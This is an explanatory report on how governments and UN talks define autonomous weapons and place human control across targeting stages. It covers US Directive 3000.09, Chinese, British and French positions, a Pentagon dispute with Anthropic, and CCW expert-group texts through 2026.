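# Regulating autonomous weapons: human control across targeting stages, predictability and accepted risk

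## What are autonomous weapons, targeting stages and decision loops?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have fielded such weapons since around 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a person to respond. Advances in sensors and machine learning are now allowing these weapons to recognise more kinds of targets and commanders to use them in more places. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what rules should apply. They broadly accept that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about how much control that requires and where people should exercise it.

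Rules and policies usually locate human control in one of two ways. Some name a stage in the process of finding and striking targets, such as choosing a target or deciding to fire. Others describe the human as in, on or out of a "decision loop". Both approaches borrow from models that soldiers and engineers developed for other purposes.

### Two definitions and an old gun

Most discussions start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The category also covers operator-supervised weapons, which let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

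The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which the department intends to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model wherever the weapon may find them. Once the operator has selected the targets, the weapon can perform functions such as tracking and identifying potential targets, timing the shot and homing in by itself. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be within the seeker's view. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

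The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same core definition but explains the mechanism. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), "without human intervention" means that a person activates the weapon and information from its sensors then triggers the use of force. The sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and the weapon compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", for example the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

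On this account, a landmine is an autonomous weapon, if an unsophisticated one, because the victim's weight sets it off. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive, although its law of war manual calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles, shows that a weapon needs little technology to meet either definition. According to the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it entered production in 1978 and service in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. The system searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input during the engagement. It does this using radar measurements and fixed criteria, without artificial intelligence in the modern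 sense. The ICRC lists close-in guns of this kind among the weapons that meet its definition.

The Phalanx is not unusual. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition, and such weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. Another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator, who then decided whether to attack.

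Those 50 illustrate the boundary between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Decision-support software informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself apply force, so neither definition covers it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects, is a decision-support system because a person decides whether to strike after receiving its output. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous either.

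Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the common definition covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most advanced AI, and that, read literally, it could include combat dogs and even human soldiers. This breadth matters for regulation because a rule written with a learning, roaming drone in mind will also cover a forty-year-old ship's gun unless its drafters exclude such weapons. States have also argued at length over the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage".

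### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed the observe-orient-decide-act loop in briefings from the 1970s onwards. A fighter observes the situation, orients (interprets what he sees in the light of training, experience and culture), decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

Boyd wanted to explain how one side wins a contest between thinking opponents. A pilot who goes through the cycle faster and more accurately than his enemy leaves the enemy responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the theory. In his later diagram it can guide action directly, without a separate decision, as when a practised pilot simply reacts. The loop therefore describes competition and tempo, and it has no step for seeking approval or checking the law.

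The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering, although policy writers who speak of a human "in the loop" often have Boyd's loop in mind. The loop in robotics is simpler than Boyd's. The ICRC summarises it as sense, think, act: the machine takes in data, processes it with its control software and acts on the result.

### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

The second model, which many people call the "kill chain", began with a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. In October 1996 he said that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that the remark became an unofficial slogan and that the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess". By the time of the Department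 of Defense (2018) joint targeting doctrine, the words had become formal steps for striking targets at short notice.

For example, a sensor finds what might be a mobile rocket launcher. Analysts fix it by establishing where it is and, as far as they can, what it is, then track it while others deliberate. The "target" step involves several decisions, because staff must choose a weapon, check for restrictions and nearby civilians, and obtain approval. A crew then engages the launcher, and analysts assess the result to see whether a second strike is necessary. The purpose of the whole process is to hit the launcher before it moves away.

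### NATO's joint targeting cycle

NATO's cycle works on a larger scale. The alliance wrote its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* primarily as guidance for commanders and staff at the joint operational level, the level that runs a campaign across land, sea and air forces. Its job is to connect political aims to individual strikes. Before the cycle opens, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves broad sets of targets, such as military supply or electric power. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, then describes six phases, working from the 2008 edition of the doctrine:

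1. Staff analyse the commander's goals and turn them into concrete tasks and effects.
2. Analysts develop individual targets from the approved sets. Others validate them, which means checking the intelligence, the rules of engagement and the law. Staff then nominate targets for approval and rank them.
3. Planners analyse capabilities: which means, violent or not, could produce the effect, and which would cause too much harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon would first appear here, as one option among several.
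4. The commander assigns a capability to each target and passes on any restrictions that have emerged.
5. The assigned unit repeats much of this planning in tactical detail and carries out the mission.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

The phases overlap in practice, and staff often go back and revise. Sari explains that under the 2021 edition, a validated target goes onto one of several lists, including a restricted list and a no-strike list. Approved targets then move to a prioritised list for execution. Before attacking, the unit must still positively identify the person or object as the target on the list.

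Staff use that full procedure, called deliberate targeting, for targets they know about in time to plan. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear unexpectedly, or that staff knew of but could not locate or did not select in time. For these, NATO forces use the find-fix-track sequence with an extra "exploit" step, and apply the same kinds of criteria faster and less formally. Because the difference between the two is time, planners can schedule a strike on a moving target if they have enough warning. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to assume that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles.

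Roorda identifies a point in the fifth phase after which no human can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can re-programme in flight, it is when re-programming stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on those it recognises, with no human involvement after release, it is the launch, which may come well before any particular tank is in view. Roorda concludes that humans stay in control through their last decision before this point and the planning behind it, so the phrase "man out of the loop" relies on a very narrow idea of the loop.

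### In, on and out of the loop

The loop labels concern a shorter stretch of this process, from the activation of a weapon to its strike.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the engagement. Anduril's Altius drone, as its maker has described its use, is an example. The drone can recognise and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. The nearest US category is the semi-autonomous weapon. (Anduril has also marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", so the label can describe how a force chooses to run a weapon as much as what the hardware can do.)

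A human on the loop supervises a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, and can interrupt it. The Phalanx is an example, since its crew can watch the system and suspend its fire. In US terms, it is operator-supervised. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, this kind of supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working control or communication link.

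When the human is out of the loop, nobody is involved after activation. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It is a loitering weapon, a cross between a drone and a missile. It flies over an area until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives on the source and explodes. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the type of signal, but which radar it hits depends on what its sensor detects.

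*Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) notes that these labels have no fixed legal meaning, and critics doubt that they measure control at all. Official doctrine still uses them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 presents "human in the loop" systems as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it.

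### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains no reference to loops or targeting phases. Its rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of these rules matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether a bridge is a lawful target can therefore change from one day to the next.

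The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether a strike on a radar is proportionate depends on who is near the radar, which the person who launches a Harpy may not know.

The rule of precautions obliges attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. Two duties under Article 57 of the protocol are directly relevant to autonomous weapons. First, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states outside the protocol. Second, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to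 civilians would be excessive. A Phalanx operator can do this by stopping the gun. Nobody can do it after releasing a weapon that cannot be recalled, so the ICRC wants commanders to assess, before activation, every strike the weapon might make, including how circumstances could foreseeably change before the strike.

States meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether these rules are enough. This 1980 UN treaty restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, which by autumn 2026 had agreed on a characterisation of such weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* points out that the group had not yet agreed on a definition.

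### What a rule about stages takes for granted

Suppose a treaty required a human to select every target. To apply it, an inspector would have to determine which step counts as selection. In NATO's process, staff narrow a pool of candidates many times, and with a tank-hunting drone, the drone itself does the last narrowing. The treaty would permit the drone if the commander selects the target by specifying a type of tank, but forbid it if the drone selects the target by matching a particular tank to that profile.

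A rule could avoid that difficulty by requiring human approval at launch, a moment anyone can identify. But approval is useful only if the person giving it can anticipate what the weapon will do afterwards. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes this predictability from reliability, using anti-radar weapons like the Harpy as an example. Such a weapon may detect and strike the right kind of signal every time, but its user still cannot foresee which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

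Approval and supervision cannot eliminate error, so any rule that permits these weapons accepts some chance that they will hit the wrong target. The US directive is unusually explicit about this. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". Unintended engagements are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and the directive's definition gives no figure for what is acceptable.

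## What do national policies require of commanders and operators?

US policy places most of its duties on the people who design, test and authorise a weapon, often years before anyone fires it. It does not require a person to approve each strike. China, the United Kingdom and France have promised to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons, but each has at some point defined the term so narrowly that the promise covered almost no real weapons.

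### Human judgement as a design requirement

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to lethal and non-lethal force, from a weapon's design to its use. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The central rule of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

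The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads the human judgement requirement in US policy as calling for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this reading, a person must assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that this use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate by itself, so the requirement does not mean that a human must be in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports to the contrary.

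Pentagon officials describe current practice in stricter terms. One told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Phalanx does select and strike targets autonomously, but without modern AI. The directive would allow the department to change its practice, and according to the revised targeting doctrine, the department may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" to keep up with the speed of war.

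The directive requires a weapon's controls to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators in what the weapon can do and how to use it lawfully.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

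In the first review, which covers the design and plans, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon can keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second review, they check that developers have demonstrated the training and controls, that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have completed their review.

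Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that arrive too fast or in too great a number
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels deployed on operations
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

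The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at equipment. A gun like the Phalanx on a crewed ship would need no senior review, because sailors supervise it and it shoots at missiles. The Navy would need approval if it wanted the same gun to select and fire at people. A new weapon that worked like the Harpy would also need approval, because nobody supervises it and it searches for targets instead of defending something.

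The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon as well as on what the hardware can do. A drone with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs review, and a commander must get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets triggers a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure "in cases of urgent military need".

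It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the process, which the department created in 2012. When campaigners asked about it in January 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. The 2023 revision was meant to make the procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but set no major new limits on what the department may develop.

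### Where the duties fall

The table below lists the directive's main duties in the order they arise. The two senior reviews apply only to weapons without an exemption or a waiver.

| Stage | Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Verify that the design allows human judgement, limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
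| Testing | Test hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | The service developing the weapon, under standards that the Pentagon's test offices oversee |
| Before fielding | Verify test results, training, controls and the final legal review | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Planning and launch | Use the weapon with appropriate care, lawfully, and consistently with its testing and approval | Commanders and operators |
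| Engagement | Stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator for input | The weapon itself, by design |
| After fielding | Watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings, and test again when necessary | The service that owns the weapon |

The US directive's only specific requirement during an engagement applies to the weapon itself. Commanders and operators must still obey the law of war, but the directive does not require anyone to watch each engagement or confirm each target. The department has already made most of the decisions that the directive regulates by the time a planner considers an autonomous weapon for a strike.

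This requires extensive testing. Testers must look for unanticipated "emergent" behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults that appear in service. After a software change, they must check that the critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's operational test director can order further tests of how the weapon behaves in that state.

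These requirements serve the directive's stated purpose of minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A weapon can therefore fail even when its software runs as written, if it meets something its designers did not foresee. The department also states that minimising the risk does not mean removing it by never engaging targets.

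### A rewrite with a September deadline

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to issue it and requires annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI and fewer barriers to deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention approving individual strikes.

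A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger to US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished revision is still possible, because the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

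Congress may put some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would codify the senior review. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also sets out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The requirement for a way to intervene or terminate would be difficult to meet for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. When the committee approved the draft, the bill still had to pass both chambers.

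The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and gives the operational test director a large role in checking them. The administration had proposed cutting the budget of the director's office by two-thirds.

Existing guidance also does not always seem to reach the people building the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and some of the ten projects are tools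 rather than weapons, so the survey is not evidence that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring after fielding, so the three officials' uncertainty is a concern, even in a small survey.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

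### How a definition shrinks a promise

China has supported some kind of prohibition in the UN talks, but on a narrow class of weapon. Its 2018 position paper to the GGE, the UN expert group, listed five basic characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal; it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task; nobody can terminate it once it has started; it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and it learns from its environment, expanding its abilities beyond what humans expect.

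If a ban covers only weapons that meet all five criteria, militaries would give up very little. Few commanders would want a weapon that attacks regardless of target and that they cannot switch off, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The termination criterion is especially easy to avoid, because a developer could add an abort command even if an operator would rarely have the time or the radio link to use it.

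In a 2022 working paper, China used these characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, comply with IHL and allow humans to suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a weapon that attacks only one kind of target, does not learn and cannot be recalled lacks two of the features of unacceptable weapons, but does not meet the conditions for acceptable ones.

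The United Kingdom once defined autonomy even more narrowly. Its Ministry of Defence stated in a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft that an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and can choose its own course of action to bring about a desired state. The ministry classed a machine that follows pre-set rules in response to its sensors as "automated". It said in the same publication that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and acknowledged that no such systems existed yet. This position left the UK free to develop weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 for differing from those of other governments.

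The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This scope is much closer to that of the American and ICRC definitions. The human involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating parameters beforehand. The newer British promise therefore covers many more weapons than the earlier one, but requires less in each case than the word "control" might suggest.

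In a 2021 opinion, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without a human commander assessing the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" lethal weapons, subject to conditions that preserve human command.

The radar-hunting Harpy comes out differently under each of these definitions:

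| Definition | Is the Harpy covered? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Allowed after senior review |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Not as "unacceptable", because it seeks only radar signals and does not learn | Outside the proposed ban |
| UK, 2017 | No, because it follows fixed rules | Outside the promise not to develop autonomous weapons |
| UK, 2022 | Yes, because it identifies, selects and attacks | Allowed if choosing the area and signal is enough human involvement |
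| France, 2021 | Not as "fully autonomous", because it cannot change its own rules | Potentially acceptable, with conditions |

The American definition is the broadest here, and it comes with a review procedure but no ban. The governments that ruled out "autonomous" weapons altogether defined them in ways that did not cover the Harpy. A country's statement that it rejects autonomous weapons therefore tells us little unless we know how that country defines them.

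These definitions all cover the weapon but not the software that helps choose its targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that governments should treat the AI-enabled kill chain as itself a weapon system, because the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets may now matter more than the drone. That would bring much of what now counts as decision support under rules for weapons, and raise the question of what say the software's supplier should have.

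### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

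Anthropic's condition was stricter than US policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review. If the Pentagon had agreed, the contract would have ruled out something its own officials could otherwise approve. The government objected that a company able to influence its models after selling them could interfere with military operations. The White House's June memorandum turned this objection into general policy. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

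Anthropic has so far won one court case and lost another over two designations that the government made under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases were about the designations, so the Pentagon and Congress still decide how much control humans have over US weapons.

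### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

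These versions differ a great deal. An autonomous weapon that selects its own targets would seem to break the agreement if humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes. But if humans need only take part in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive, send out hundreds of autonomous drones and still comply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which version it meant or how anyone would monitor compliance.

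VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the US-China agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention military decisions. The leaders did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen with Russian President Vladimir Putin, but the passage quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) is about nuclear war, which the three reaffirmed "cannot be won and must never be fought".

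An earlier US-Chinese understanding was narrower but better documented. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two governments have not jointly published anything comparable on conventional weapons, although they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

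## What have the UN talks agreed about human control?

In September 2026 the GGE, the expert group of the 128 parties to the CCW, agreed by consensus that autonomous weapons need control and human judgement if their use is to comply with the law. Its report is not binding. Most of the control measures it negotiated apply before anyone activates a weapon, and none requires a person to approve each strike. In the final days of the talks, the group dropped several clauses that many delegations wanted to keep, including one that required the weapons to be predictable.

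### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't be transferred to a machine, and that states should check whether new weapons are lawful. On control, the principles refer only to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so governments with very different practices could all claim to follow them.

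In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of producing a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". This let states work on the content of possible rules before deciding whether the rules would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. He told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group worked by consensus, so any party could block the result.

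### What the December 2025 text asked of states

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It prohibits some weapons and uses, and regulates the rest.

The prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that forces could not use in compliance with IHL for some other reason. States would also have to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

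Most of this repeats existing law, and no technical feature, such as machine learning or the lack of a radio link, is enough to put a weapon in the prohibited tier. A government that considers its own weapons lawful would therefore not have to give anything up.

One prohibition that deals more directly with autonomy forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Whether a use is forbidden therefore depends on the place and time of the attack as well as on the weapon. For example, it might be permissible to launch a radar-hunting Harpy at an isolated stretch of coast, but not at a city where the user does not know who is near the radars.

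The text lists measures that states should take to provide "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons it does not prohibit. Further measures cover the rest of the weapon's life. The table shows the stage that each measure would mainly govern.

| Measure | What states should do | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances | Study, development and purchase |
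| Review of changes | Check compliance again if a modification significantly affects targeting functions or expected effects | After modification |
| Testing | Establish what the weapon can and cannot do, including in realistic simulations | Before deployment, then as needed |
| Training | Teach operators and their commanders those capabilities and limits | Before deployment, then as needed |
| Chain of command | Operate the weapon under responsible command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Planning and authorisation |
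| Operational limits | Restrict the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Planning, with effect until the mission ends |
| Place and object | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Planning, with effect until the mission ends |
| Mission parameters | Prevent the weapon from significantly changing them without human intervention | Design, with effect after activation |
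| Deactivation | Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism, or both | Design, with effect after activation |
| Investigation | Maintain ways to investigate, report and act on possible violations | After the attack |

The operational limits constrain an attack most. Suppose a commander sends out a tank-hunting drone and restricts it to tanks, one valley, forty minutes and two strikes. Nobody chooses which tanks it hits, but the commander knows that it can make at most two mistaken attacks, both within that valley and time. The two-strike limit does not cap the number of people hurt, since a single strike beside a crowded road could kill many.

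The deactivation measure joins its options with "and/or", so a weapon that destroys itself after a set time would satisfy it even if nobody could recall the weapon. An operator could not then stop an attack after learning that the target was civilian, although existing law requires attackers to cancel an attack when that becomes apparent.

The measure on mission parameters is mainly about weapons that learn. For example, a drone could not use what it learned in flight to extend its search to a new type of vehicle. Turkey later stated for the record that it understood the measure to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could include firing at whatever attacks the drone.

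Under the text, states should also reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. This bias matters most when a person supervises or approves engagements, which the text permits but does not require.

### The July draft and the Red Cross proposals

In den Bosch turned the rolling text into a draft final report in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would require states to ensure that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions were "adequately predictable and reliable". This requirement is absent from the December version. The same clause in the draft also covered traceability and explainability.

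The draft did not define these words. Researchers from Nottingham University, who took part as observers, later offered definitions:

- Predictability is the ability to anticipate a system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions.
- Reliability is the probability that it functions correctly.
- Traceability means recording and keeping enough information to reconstruct what it did.
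- Explainability means being able to understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour.

The July draft also dropped the December text's restriction that states use autonomous weapons only against military objects. The ICRC asked the group to restore it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Under IHL, other objects can become military objectives because of their location, purpose or use, but they can also lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it.

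This limit would still allow the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, and the Harpy, which attacks military radars. It would bar forces from using autonomous weapons against bridges, warehouses or requisitioned lorries, even when a crewed aircraft could lawfully attack them.

The ICRC's other proposal was to ban the development or use of autonomous weapons that would be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of legal violations. They might attack civilians, or fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. The ICRC also warns that police forces might use such weapons if anyone developed them, and that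 states or armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could meet that standard.

When the group began its last session on 31 August, Sri Lanka and the Holy See supported a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript. The Holy See also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose use could be expected to kill civilians incidentally. That would be much stricter than the proportionality rule, which allows some incidental civilian deaths.

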